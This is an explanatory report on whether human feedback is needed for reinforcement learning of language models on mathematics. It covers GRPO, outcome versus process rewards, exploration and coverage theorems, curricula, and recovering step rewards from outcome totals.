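# Is human feedback needed to guide AI exploration in very large search spaces such as mathematical reasoning?

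## The question and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scorer rates the attempt, and an update makes high-rated attempts more likely next time. AI laboratories use this method to make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, better at mathematics. But a model can write vastly more texts than any computer could try, and almost none of them correctly solves a hard problem. Some argue that people therefore have to guide the search by judging steps, supplying solutions or choosing problems. Others argue that scoring the final result can be enough, and that human judgement may even limit what the system finds.

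The dispute combines two questions. The first is whether a search this large needs any guidance beyond a score for the final result, and the second is whether that guidance has to come from people. Someone can answer yes to the first and no to the second, because programs and other models can also score steps and pick problems.

### The size of the search

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 and an answer of 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text. The model has 50,000 options for the first token, 50,000 for the second, and so on, which makes

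50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

possible answers. The set of all outputs that a system could produce for a problem is its search space. It grows exponentially with length, since every further token multiplies it by 50,000.

The search space of Go, a board game long famous for being too large to search exhaustively, is small by comparison. The board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are at most 3^361, or about 10^172, arrangements of stones. Sequences of moves are more like sequences of tokens than arrangements of stones are. With at most 361 choices per move, a game of 200 moves can go in fewer than 10^512 ways.

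Real training runs allow longer answers than the example. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2024) set a limit of 1,024 tokens. The company's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero with answers of up to 65,536 tokens. Even with the example's smaller vocabulary, the number of possible texts of that length has more than 300,000 digits. R1-Zero's training run had 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million attempts in total.

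These counts overstate the difficulty, because the search doesn't choose tokens uniformly at random. Reinforcement learning starts from a base model, a language model that has learned mostly from human-written text and gives gibberish almost no probability. The model is called a policy when it is treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token or step. The difficulty of the search depends on the policy's coverage, which is how much probability it already gives to good solutions.

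Small differences in coverage compound over a long answer. If the policy gives each token of a particular 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.999, it writes that solution in more than one attempt out of three. At 0.99 per token, the chance is about one in 23,000, and at 0.9 it is below 10^-45, too small for any computer to ever reach by sampling. The chance of solving the problem is higher, since a problem usually has many acceptable solutions and many wordings of each. But it still depends on length, so theorists track the number of steps in an attempt, called the horizon and written H. In what follows, a hard problem is one on which the base model's success rate is near zero even over many attempts.

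### Trial and error with a language model

The most common recipe for this kind of training comes from *DeepSeekMath* and goes by the name of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It works in a loop:

1. Take a problem and let the current model write several complete attempts at it. Each attempt is a rollout.
2. Score every rollout.
3. Compare each score with the average of the group.
4. Adjust the model so that the tokens of above-average rollouts become more probable and those of below-average rollouts less probable. Then go back to the start with the adjusted model.

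The comparison in the third step produces a number called the advantage. If the G rollouts in a group earn rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G.

DeepSeek used 16 rollouts per problem for R1-Zero. Suppose four are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the other twelve receive 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.25 gives each correct rollout an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Much of the case for guidance depends on this fact.

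Older methods trained a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt was going. The group average replaces this second model. Shao and colleagues point out that such a model is hard to train accurately when only the last token of an answer receives a score.

The formula above leaves out a step in the original, which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticised this division because it gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. With sixteen rollouts, the division doubles every advantage when eight succeed. When only one succeeds, it multiplies every advantage by about four, raising that of the lone success from +0.94 to +3.87. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, objects that evenly split problems carry the most information.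 The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the formula without the division, as used here. The case for dropping the division is less clear-cut for very hard problems, since the original formula gives the most weight to rare successes. Neither version helps when every rollout in a group fails.

GRPO also caps the effect of any single update and penalizes drift from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the policy. Shao and colleagues set the weight of that penalty at 0.04. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek lowered it to 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps, which allowed the policy to move much further from the patterns it had learned from human text.

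### What the scorer looks at

An outcome reward is a score for the final result only, such as a correct answer or an accepted proof, while a process reward is a score for each intermediate step. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) makes the same distinction, using the terms outcome supervision and process supervision.

Step scores can come from a person, a program or a trained model. A model trained to score steps is called a process reward model. *A Survey on Feedback-based Multi-step Reasoning for Large Language Models on Mathematics* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one common design, in which annotators label each step by whether the solution has been correct up to that point, and the model learns to predict the labels. A language model can also produce the labels. For the system Math-Shepherd, researchers had a language model complete a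 solution many times from a given step and used the share of completions that reached the right answer as that step's label.

Under GRPO, the two kinds of reward lead to different updates. With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout has the same advantage. With process rewards, Shao and colleagues calculate a token's advantage by adding up the normalized scores of the current step and all later ones, so early and late tokens can have different advantages.

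A verifier is whatever decides whether an answer or proof is correct. R1-Zero's verifier was a set of simple rules. The model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a program compared it with the known answer. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind (2024), writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software checks every inference, and each verified proof goes back into training. Every step of a Lean proof that passes is valid, whereas a boxed answer can be correct even if the reasoning behind it is flawed. Both verifiers can still provide outcome rewards, because scoring can wait until the attempt is complete.

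To measure how often a model succeeds when it may try repeatedly, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of about 63%. Pass@k measures how likely the model is to find a solution at least once in k attempts, so it can be high even when the model rarely succeeds on a single attempt.

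### Finding a solution and learning from it

Reinforcement learning faces two difficulties here. Exploration is the business of finding attempts that earn reward at all. Credit assignment is the business of working out which steps of an attempt caused its success or failure. A problem that DeepSeek prints from the training of R1-Zero can illustrate both. Given a > 1, it asks for the sum of the real solutions of

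√(a − √(a + x)) = x.

Squaring twice gives x⁴ − 2ax² − x + a² − a = 0, a fourth-degree equation in x with no obvious next step. The trick is to treat a as the unknown, which makes the equation quadratic, and it then factors into (a − x² − x − 1)(a − x² + x) = 0. Exploration fails if a model never tries this trick and has no other way to solve the equation, because it can then generate thousands of rollouts that all receive zero reward.

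A rollout that does find the factors must still rule out the second one, which would force x = 0 and a = 0 and so contradict a > 1. If it drops that factor without giving a reason, solves the first, and arrives at the correct answer, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, an outcome reward strengthens the unjustified step exactly as much as the clever step of finding the factors. If the rollout had found the factors but made a mistake in the last line, the update would have made that clever step less likely. These errors in assigning credit tend to average out over many rollouts, but that takes more computing.

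Labelling each step directly addresses the second difficulty, telling good steps from bad. It helps with the first, reaching a first success, only if some rollouts make partial progress that a scorer can recognise. A remark such as "treat a as the unknown" makes a first success likely but leaves the ordinary update to separate good steps from bad.

### Where people enter

People contribute to such systems at several points, and arguments about "human guidance" often move from one to another without notice.

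- Text for pretraining. The base model learns from what people have written. For *DeepSeekMath* this included 120 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, which a classifier selected with some help from human annotators.
- Worked solutions. A model can imitate complete human solutions before or during reinforcement learning. It can also start from part of one. A part of a solution, or advice about it, shown to the model in training to make success more likely is a hint.
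- Labels on steps. A person reads an attempt and marks each line as right or wrong.
- Grades on whole proofs. A mathematician reads a finished argument and gives it a mark, as a juror at an olympiad does.
- Choice of problems. Someone decides what the model practises on, and often supplies the reference answers as well. A choice or ordering of training problems, usually from easier to harder, is a curriculum.
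- Live hints. A person watches the system work on a problem and suggests a lemma or a change of direction.

In the narrow sense, human feedback means people's judgements of the model's own work, such as step labels, proof grades, and live hints that respond to something the model has written. This excludes textbooks in the training data, although they may help the search more than grades do.

Whether DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned without human feedback depends on the definition. By the narrow definition, it had no human feedback on its mathematics, because DeepSeek gave it no human-written reasoning to imitate between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and no person graded its steps. The broadest definition also counts the large body of human text its base model had learned from and the reference answers its verifier relied on, so by that definition R1-Zero had human help from the start.

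### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that people must guide the search has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that AI cannot solve hard problems in very large search spaces from outcome rewards alone, so people must supply the missing guidance. The weak form is that some kind of guidance, whether or not it comes from people, saves a great deal of effort compared with outcome rewards alone.

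The strong claim would be false if outcome rewards were sufficient, or if they were insufficient but a machine could supply what is missing. The claim also depends on what counts as guidance. If pretraining on human text counts, then every ordinary language model has had human guidance and the claim is close to trivial. It becomes a real prediction if "guidance" means feedback in the narrow sense, or at least some human contribution after pretraining. The weak claim is about quantities, including annotators' time as well as computing. Wei and colleagues note that the expense of labelling steps drives some researchers back to outcome rewards.

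The best-known advocates of step-level feedback defend something close to the weak claim. In 2023 OpenAI argued that process supervision trains a more reliable scorer than outcome supervision, although a 2022 study had found little difference between the two. It also argued, on safety grounds, that rewarding approved steps leads a model to reason in ways people endorse. Neither argument implies that outcome rewards cannot work. Shao and colleagues come closer to the strong claim when they write that outcome supervision "may not be sufficient and efficient" for complex mathematics. Only the doubt about sufficiency goes beyond the weak claim, and both doubts are hedged. They then used step scores from a trained model, so even if outcome supervision is insufficient, the guidance did not have to come from a person.

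On the other side, DeepSeek says it skipped human demonstrations for R1-Zero because it hypothesised that human-defined reasoning patterns may restrict what a model explores. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the fullest statement of this view. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, also wrote a 2019 essay on what he called the "bitter lesson", which The Decoder summarises as the thesis that methods using massive computing power and little built-in knowledge eventually beat human intuition. David Silver, his former doctoral student, led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind until he left to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*).

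Their argument concerns both data and rewards. They write that in mathematics, the knowledge a model can extract from human data is approaching a limit, and that new theorems are by definition absent from existing human writing. To go further, they argue, a system must generate its own data by acting and observing the results. Their example is AlphaProof, which began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. The AlphaProof paper, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, also credits learning "from grounded experience".

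Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on human prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an action is good before anyone has seen its consequences. A system that learns from these judgements cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues, so the expert's understanding limits what the system can learn. Silver and Sutton instead want grounded rewards, which come from the environment itself.

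This objection applies well to a grader who marks down an unfamiliar but promising step. It has less force against a mathematician who checks a finished proof, because people can often verify an argument they could not have found, and a valid proof is the result the system is meant to produce. A proof checker removes the problem for mathematics written in formal language, but someone or something still has to judge proofs written in ordinary prose.

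Silver and Sutton also give human data a larger role than their essay's title suggests. They say that strong priors from human data have reduced the reliance on exploration in language models, which is the weak claim applied to pretraining. They expect that "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning". They also count human reactions as grounded when these report a consequence, such as whether a cake tasted good to someone who ate it. Their objection is to letting human opinion limit how capable a system can become. A researcher could agree with that and still want people to choose the problems or write the first hundred thousand proofs.

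## Theorems on finding a first correct solution

A model that trains on outcome rewards can't learn from a correct solution until it has written one. How long that takes depends on how many steps the solution needs and how often the model gets each step right.

### The odds of a fifty-step solution

Suppose a solution needs 50 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, regardless of the earlier steps. A complete attempt then succeeds with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.005, and 64 attempts contain at least one success about 28% of the time. At 0.7 per step, an attempt's success probability falls to 0.7^50, about 2 in 100 million.

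The model needs fewer attempts if a checker marks each step as soon as it is written and the model can rewrite a wrong step until it passes. If the model gets a step right with probability p on each try, it needs 1/p tries per step on average, or 50/p for 50 steps. When p is 0.7, that is an average of about 71 tries at individual steps.

| Probability per step | Complete attempts until the first success (average) | Step attempts with a checker (average) |
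|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.7 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 194 | 56 |
| 0.8 | 70,000 | 63 |
| 0.7 | 56 million | 71 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 quadrillion | 100 |

For a solution of H steps, the average number of complete attempts is 1/p^H, which grows exponentially with H. With the checker, the number of step attempts is H/p, which grows only in proportion to H.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a version of this contrast. In its setting, a response has N tokens with k options each, and every problem has exactly one correct response. If the model can have each partial response checked, it can redraw a token until it passes, and the number of checks grows with N × k in the worst case. If only complete responses can be checked, the number can grow with k^N.

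A hint instead reduces the number of steps that remain. *E3-TIR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model must make eight correct turns in a row and gets each right with probability 0.4, so it succeeds about once in 1,500 attempts. If it starts from the first six turns of an expert solution, only two turns remain, and there is about a 75% chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

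### Why real models can beat this estimate

The estimate assumes that any wrong step makes the whole attempt fail, but a model can notice a mistake and go back. Suppose the model that gets 70% of its steps right also repairs 80% of its wrong steps before continuing. Its probability of getting each step right, after repairs, is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, and a complete attempt succeeds 4.5% of the time instead of twice in 100 million. Even unreliable self-correction can therefore replace much of the checking that would otherwise have to come from outside the model.

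Most problems also have many correct solutions, and a step that departs from one proof may lead to another. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by defining coverage in terms of the combined probability of all the best responses to a problem. If a thousand different solutions each have a probability of 1 in 100 million, a model finds one of them in about 100,000 attempts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theorem leaves out this benefit of multiple solutions because it assumes a single correct response.

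The estimate also assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, as Guo and colleagues do in their example. In practice, a model that chooses a good approach tends to get most later steps right. If half of all attempts start well and have a 0.98 probability of getting each step right, while the other half start badly and have a probability of 0.42, the average is still 0.7 per step, but 18% of attempts now succeed. Average step accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often a model solves a problem.

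None of this helps much if the solution depends on one idea that the model almost never generates, such as treating *a* as the unknown in the equation from R1-Zero's training.

### What happens when every attempt fails

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method and the basis of GRPO, moves the model's parameters in the direction

∇J = average over rollouts y of r(y) × ∇ log π(y).

Here J is the expected reward, r(y) is the reward of rollout y, and π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to y. The factor ∇ log π(y) is the direction that makes y more likely. With rewards of 0 or 1, a failed rollout adds nothing to the average. Huang and colleagues point out that the estimated gradient is therefore zero unless the batch contains a correct rollout.

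GRPO multiplies by the advantage instead of the reward, so a failed rollout can also contribute if another rollout in its group succeeded. If they all fail, every advantage is zero and this gradient vanishes too. The penalty for drifting from the reference model may still change the parameters, but it pulls the model back towards the reference and contains no information about the problem.

If the model has a 0.9 chance of getting each step right, 92% of groups of 16 attempts at the 50-step problem contain no correct solution, so training is slow but possible. If the chance is 0.7, only one group in about 3.5 million contains a correct solution. Even if DeepSeek had spent all 5.3 million attempts of R1-Zero's training run on this problem, the run would have had only about a 9% chance of producing a correct solution, assuming the model didn't improve in the meantime.

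Better estimates of the gradient wouldn't solve the problem. With rewards of 0 or 1 on a single problem, J is simply the success probability p, and by the chain rule

∇p = p × ∇ log p.

So even a computer that averaged over every possible rollout would usually find a tiny gradient when p is tiny.

A good base model does not guarantee that training will keep finding correct solutions, because after the first update the rollouts come from a changed policy. Huang and colleagues construct a problem on which the base model writes the best response at least one time in six. REINFORCE makes that response exponentially rare before its probability recovers, even though the expected reward rises throughout. They call this coverage collapse, and it occurs even with exact gradients.

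Their construction relies on partial rewards, which can draw the policy towards responses that are good but not the best. On a single problem with rewards of 0 or 1, the expected reward is the success probability, so the two always rise and fall together. The result is therefore less of a concern for mathematics graded only as right or wrong. Their remedy, which they prove works for a simplified class of models, needs no human judgement. It penalizes drift from a reference model and regularly replaces that reference with the latest policy. DeepSeek similarly replaced its reference model when it trained R1-Zero.

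### A lower bound on the number of samples

More sophisticated algorithms might search better than REINFORCE. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves a limit that applies to a wide range of them.

In their framework, an algorithm can draw samples from the model, each of which is a complete response to a prompt, and can query the reward of any response it has sampled. It can query only those responses because sampling is its only access to what the model might write. The number of samples, T_comp, measures computation. The number of reward queries, T_data, measures feedback, which may come from a program or a person.

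The theorem concerns linear-softmax policies. These describe each response y to a prompt x by a list of d numbers, its features φ(x, y). Training learns a list of weights θ, one for each feature, and changes the base model's probabilities according to

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β),

where ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ is the weighted sum of the features. This resembles training only the last layer of a language model. The number β sets the strength of a penalty on drift from the base model, much like the one in GRPO.

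Let π* be the policy with the best balance between reward and penalty. The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which π* raises the probability of any response:

C_cov = max over x and y of π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x).

Foster and colleagues describe it informally as the number of responses one must draw from the base model before a high reward turns up by chance. If R_max is the highest possible reward, their lower bound is

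T_comp ≳ min{C_cov, exp(R_max / β)},

where the symbol ≳ leaves out smaller factors. The exponential term is a ceiling, since π* can never raise a response's probability by more than exp(R_max / β).

The 50-step problem at 0.7 per step illustrates the bound. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Then π* multiplies the odds of a correct solution by exp(1/β). With β = 0.02 that factor is exp(50), which raises the success probability from about 2 in 100 million to nearly 1 and makes C_cov about 56 million. In the worst case, then, any algorithm in the framework needs tens of millions of samples.

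A stronger penalty lowers the bound because it makes the target policy, π*, less likely to solve the problem. With β = 0.1, the ceiling is exp(10) and C_cov falls to about 22,000, but π* solves the problem only once in about 2,500 attempts.

The proof hides one good response among very many others. An algorithm can search through the possible weights until it finds a policy that favours the hidden response, which takes a number of samples exponential in d. It can also sample from the base model until the response appears, which takes about C_cov samples. For rewards of at most 1, the formal theorem has 1/(2β) in the exponent instead of 1/β, and it includes another term for the search through weights. That term stops mattering once d is at least 1/β³, or 125,000 features when β = 0.02. The theorem does not cover algorithms that query the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses,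 which is impractical for long texts.

This worst-case result shows that some problems with a given coverage are this hard, but a particular mathematical problem may have structure that makes it easier. The construction also uses only one prompt, so it excludes learning something on an easier problem and applying it to the hard one.

### Saving reward queries without saving samples

Careful exploration can greatly reduce the amount of feedback needed. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the learner has to estimate d weights. Once it has scored a few responses with similar features, scoring another like them adds little information, so it can save queries by asking only about responses whose features differ from those already scored. An earlier algorithm, XPO, explores in a similar way, and the number of reward queries it needs doesn't depend on coverage.

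Within the framework, the learner can still obtain informative responses only by sampling. Even if it has a good idea of which features a correct solution would have, it may have to generate millions of responses before one with those features appears. Exploration can therefore reduce T_data but can't bring T_comp below the bound.

Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few reward queries and comes close to the lower bound on samples. It has two phases:

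1. The algorithm draws many pairs of responses from the base model. It asks for the rewards of a pair only if the difference between the two responses' features is poorly represented among the pairs it has already scored. The number of scored pairs stays small however many it draws.
2. It fits a reward model to the scores and uses this model to decide which of the base model's responses to keep, ignoring predictions in directions where it has too little data. It asks for the rewards of the responses it keeps, refits the reward model, and repeats.

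The number of reward queries grows roughly with d² and doesn't depend on C_cov. The number of samples is proportional to C_cov times the square of the number of reward queries, times some further factors. Producing one answer with the finished policy can also take about C_cov samples from the base model, or about 56 million on the 50-step problem.

Foster and colleagues also show why the extra drafting and filtering matter. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, an algorithm that changes only the training objective and always explores with ordinary linear-softmax policies cannot keep both its number of reward queries and its running time polynomial, even when coverage is good.

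The saving in reward queries depends on each reward giving information about other responses too. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's setting, a reward of 0 shows only that the scored response was wrong, and the number of reward queries can grow exponentially with response length. Marking a final answer right or wrong looks more like their setting, so Foster and colleagues' result probably overstates how much feedback good exploration can save in mathematics.

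Reducing the number of queries saves human work when people provide the rewards. A program can often compute rewards with little compute, so sampling is then more likely to be the bottleneck.

Foster and colleagues designed their algorithms for linear-softmax policies, but they consider their lower bounds relevant to other kinds of model too. They name the extension to nonlinear policies as perhaps the most important open question. A linear-softmax policy can only reweight features that the base model already has. Full training changes every layer and might create features that make a hard solution easier to reach.

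### Exploring step by step

Foster and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that explores one token, or one longer step such as a lemma, at a time. Its cost depends on token-level coverage, which compares π* with the base model at a single step:

C_cond = max over steps h of π*(a_h | x, a_1, …, a_{h−1}) / π_base(a_h | x, a_1, …, a_{h−1}),

where a_h is the token or lemma at step h, and the maximum also runs over all prompts and beginnings. The coverage coefficient of a whole response multiplies such factors together, so C_cond can be at most 2 while C_cov is at least 2^H. On the 50-step problem, a policy that gets every step right raises each step's probability by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Multiplied over 50 steps, this makes 56 million.

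The step-by-step algorithm needs a number of samples polynomial in C_cond, H and the other parameters. It uses no step labels and still receives rewards only for complete responses. It works backwards from the last step, learning which continuations of a partial response lead to high reward, and it can restart from a partial response it has seen before.

This improvement also requires the best policy to be a linear-softmax policy at every step. Roughly, a simple linear formula must be able to predict which next step is worth taking from the features of an unfinished solution. Features that good would already contain much of the information that a step checker provides. A reward that is linear in the features doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds, and whether a language model's internal features come close to satisfying it is an empirical question. Foster and colleagues call the result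 a proof of concept.

### Learning from easier problems

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when training includes easier versions of a problem. The model is given a starting point and a shuffled list of arrows between numbered points, which form two separate chains of n points each. It has to name the last point on the chain that contains the starting point. It writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it receives a reward of 1 for the correct end and 0 for the other.

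The obvious method is to follow the arrows from the starting point. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no Transformer of fixed depth can always give the answer in one step, so the model has to write intermediate points. The path can be inefficient. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct a model that mostly steps backwards along the arrows but, after a long detour, almost always reaches the correct end.

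Examples that start near the end of a chain are easy because they need few steps. If a fixed share of the training examples starts within a constant distance of the end, the model learns to step forward with probability at least 1 − ε within a training time at most proportional to n²/ε², so doubling the length of the chains multiplies this bound by four. The trained model also steps forward reliably from starting points farther from the end than any in its training examples.

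If every training example instead starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, training leaves the model's distribution of attempts nearly unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

The model fails here despite being rewarded often. An attempt can end at only two points, so an untrained model is right about half the time. But if it starts far from the end, it will almost certainly jump between the chains on the way, and after a long jump it is equally likely to reach either end. A small change in how it takes steps then hardly affects its chance of reward, so the rewards contain almost no information about which steps were good. In the terms of the previous section, this is a failure of credit assignment more than of exploration.

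When the model starts close to the end of a chain, it often reaches the end before making any such jump. Stepping forward then clearly increases its reward, so the update makes forward steps more likely. The theorem assumes that the model initially treats all points alike, so what it learns near the end applies everywhere.

The model in these proofs is much simpler than a real one. It is a one-layer Transformer with linear attention that starts with a slight preference for stepping forward. Training follows exact gradients and changes only some of the parameters. The positive theorem also needs a technical condition that excludes examples of intermediate difficulty, though Ran-Milo and colleagues think this is an artefact of the proof. They report that the main effects persist in small experiments that remove most of these simplifications.

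They also trained larger models on systems of arithmetic equations in which variables depend on one another. The reward depended on the final answer and the required format. In one experiment, they used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, and tested it on problems of complexity 15. In another, they imitated the whole process at a smaller scale with a Qwen-style model that had learned from worked solutions to simpler problems of the same type, and tested it on problems of complexity 20.

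| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, tested at complexity 15 | Qwen-style model, tested at complexity 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the test complexity | 52.9% | 43.15% |
| Even mix from 1 up to the test complexity | 96.2% | 84.77% |
| Even mix that stops short of it (at 10 and 17) | 91.6% | 78.68% |

The models in the last row never trained on the hardest problems, yet did far better on them than models trained only on those problems. In another experiment, Ran-Milo and colleagues kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems fixed, and found that including easy problems still helped. Training only on very easy problems did not carry over to the hard ones.

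An accuracy of 52.9% isn't the total failure that the theorem describes, so the experiments are better evidence that easy problems help than that learning is impossible without them. They also cover only one kind of problem, whose difficulty a program can freely adjust.

The spacing of difficulty levels among the training problems may also matter. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small Transformer that can already carry out single operations and has to learn to chain them. Beyond a critical number of operations, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small. If the training problems range smoothly from short to long, the model learns the short ones first, which makes slightly longer ones learnable, without anyone having to schedule the order. Large gaps between difficulty levels cause long plateaus.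 The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths.

Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, allows a large gap between easy and hard examples. In their task, the same rule applies to short and long chains, so a model can learn the whole rule from a few easy examples. But in much of mathematics, solving a harder problem requires an idea that the easier ones don't contain.

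### Does it follow that people must help?

Under their assumptions, the theorems support the claim that a search that relies on outcome rewards can fail when coverage is low or every problem is hard, and that something then has to improve coverage or supply easier problems. The argument for human feedback also requires that people do this, which doesn't follow from the theorems.

Some kinds of human feedback wouldn't help the model find a first correct solution sooner. Foster and colleagues' lower bound is on the number of samples from the model, and it applies whether the rewards come from a person or a program. If a mathematician graded only the finished attempts at the 50-step problem as right or wrong, the model would still need about 56 million attempts on average to produce the first success. Partial credit could reduce that number if the mathematician could recognise promising failures.

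Other kinds of help avoid the bound by changing its conditions. A worked solution gives the algorithm a response it didn't have to sample, and a hint shortens the part of the solution the model must find. Machines can supply such help as well as people can. The expert solutions in Guo and colleagues' experiments, for example, came from a dataset of synthetic examples. In the arithmetic experiments of Ran-Milo and colleagues, lowering a complexity setting was enough to produce easier problems.

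The results on coverage show why human-written text matters to the search, since today's base models get much of their coverage from it. But these results give no reason to think that people must also judge the model's attempts.

The theorems also don't show that machines can always provide the help. Moving the starting point closer to the end makes the two-chain task easier, but an open conjecture has no similarly simple adjustment. It may be unclear which simpler problems would help a model learn the missing idea, and a mathematician's sense of what to try first could be hard to replace. Experiments are needed to show whether a program or another model can make that choice as well as a mathematician.

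## Theorems on scoring steps versus scoring results

If a model sometimes solves a problem, it has successes to learn from in training. The main difficulty is then credit assignment, because the outcome reward is a single number for a solution that may have dozens of steps. The number of extra attempts a learner needs when it gets one final score instead of H step scores depends mostly on how the final score relates to the steps.

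For example, a task might have 40 steps, each with one right option and one wrong one. If the scorer marks every step, one attempt reveals the whole solution, because a wrong mark means that the other option was right. If the scorer reports only how many of the 40 steps were right, 41 attempts are enough. The learner makes one attempt, then changes one step at a time and sees whether the count rises or falls. If the scorer reports only whether all 40 steps were right, each failure rules out one of 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible attempts, so the learner needs about 550 billion attempts on average.

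### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied the case where an attempt's result is the sum of the rewards for its actions. In their model, an attempt passes through states s_1, …, s_H, where a state is the situation before a step, and takes an action a_h in each state s_h. The individual rewards are hidden, and the learner sees only their total R, which lies between 0 and 1. Learning is offline, meaning that the learner has a fixed set of n attempts produced by an earlier policy and can't make new ones.

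Their method is ordinary least squares. From a set of candidate reward functions, the learner picks the function r̂ whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals:

r̂ = the r that minimises the sum over attempts of (r(s_1, a_1) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)².

The learner fits r̂ on half of the data, uses it to fill in step rewards on the other half, then runs any offline algorithm that requires step rewards.

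Errors in the fitted function may cancel. The function could rate an early step too high and a later one too low by the same amount and still match every total. A policy that followed the overrated step with a different ending would then look better than it is.

Whether this happens depends on coverage. The coverage coefficient of the previous section compares the probabilities of whole responses. State-action coverage compares single steps:

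C_sa(π) = max over steps h, states s and actions a of d_π(s, a) / d_data(s, a),

where d is the probability that an attempt reaches state s at step h and takes action a there. Suppose that coin flips produced the data for the 40-step task and that a state records only the step number. Every action then appears in half of the attempts, so C_sa is 2. Any particular complete attempt has a probability of 1 in 2^40, so coverage of whole attempts is about 1.1 trillion.

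The theorem needs only the smaller number. If the true reward function is among the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

|estimated value of π − true value of π| ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C_sa(π) × log(N/δ) / n),

where N is the number of candidate functions and a policy's value is its expected total reward. To push the error below ε, the learner needs a number of attempts proportional to H³ × C_sa / ε², apart from the logarithm. Doubling the number of steps multiplies this by eight, whereas a cost proportional to 2^H would be squared.

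The proof uses the fact that what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the attempt reached it. Many different beginnings lead to a frequently visited state, and many different endings follow it. If the error of r̂ varied from one beginning to another, it couldn't cancel against every ending, and it would show up in some totals. The errors before and after the state must therefore each be nearly constant. Constant errors that cancel also cancel for any new policy that passes through the same state, so the learner can compare policies correctly even though it may never recover the true reward of each step.

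This argument is much weaker for text. If the state is everything written so far, two different beginnings never lead to the same state, and the last state contains the whole attempt. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that state-action coverage then essentially becomes coverage of whole attempts. For the 50-step problem where a model gets each step right with probability 0.7, the coefficient is again about 56 million. It could be much smaller if a learner treated partial solutions as the same state whenever they had established the same facts. For example, a solution that has proved a lemma by induction leaves the same work to do as one that has proved it by contradiction. The theorem doesn't show whether language models merge states in this way.

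The theorem also assumes that the data contain good solutions. If the data never contain a step that the best policy needs, C_sa for that policy is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The result therefore addresses credit assignment but not exploration. Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of step rewards in experiments probably comes from limitations of the algorithms, since outcome data contain enough information in principle. In mathematics, this conclusion is sound only for problems whose solutions the data already cover.

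### Turning success rates into step rewards

A learner that can restart from a partial solution has another way to obtain step rewards. Take any policy μ, which may be the current model or a weaker one. Let V(s) be the probability that μ succeeds from the partial solution s, and let Q(s, a) be that probability after it adds the step a. The advantage of the step is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

This advantage compares one step with what μ would do on average from the same point, whereas in GRPO "advantage" means a comparison between whole attempts.

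Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy μ can serve as process rewards. The reason is an identity known as the performance difference lemma:

value of π = value of μ + expected sum of A(s_h, a_h) over the steps of π's attempts.

The value of μ does not depend on π, so the policy that collects the most advantage also succeeds most often. If the learner has only estimates of the advantages, the possible loss grows with H and with the square root of coverage times the estimation error.

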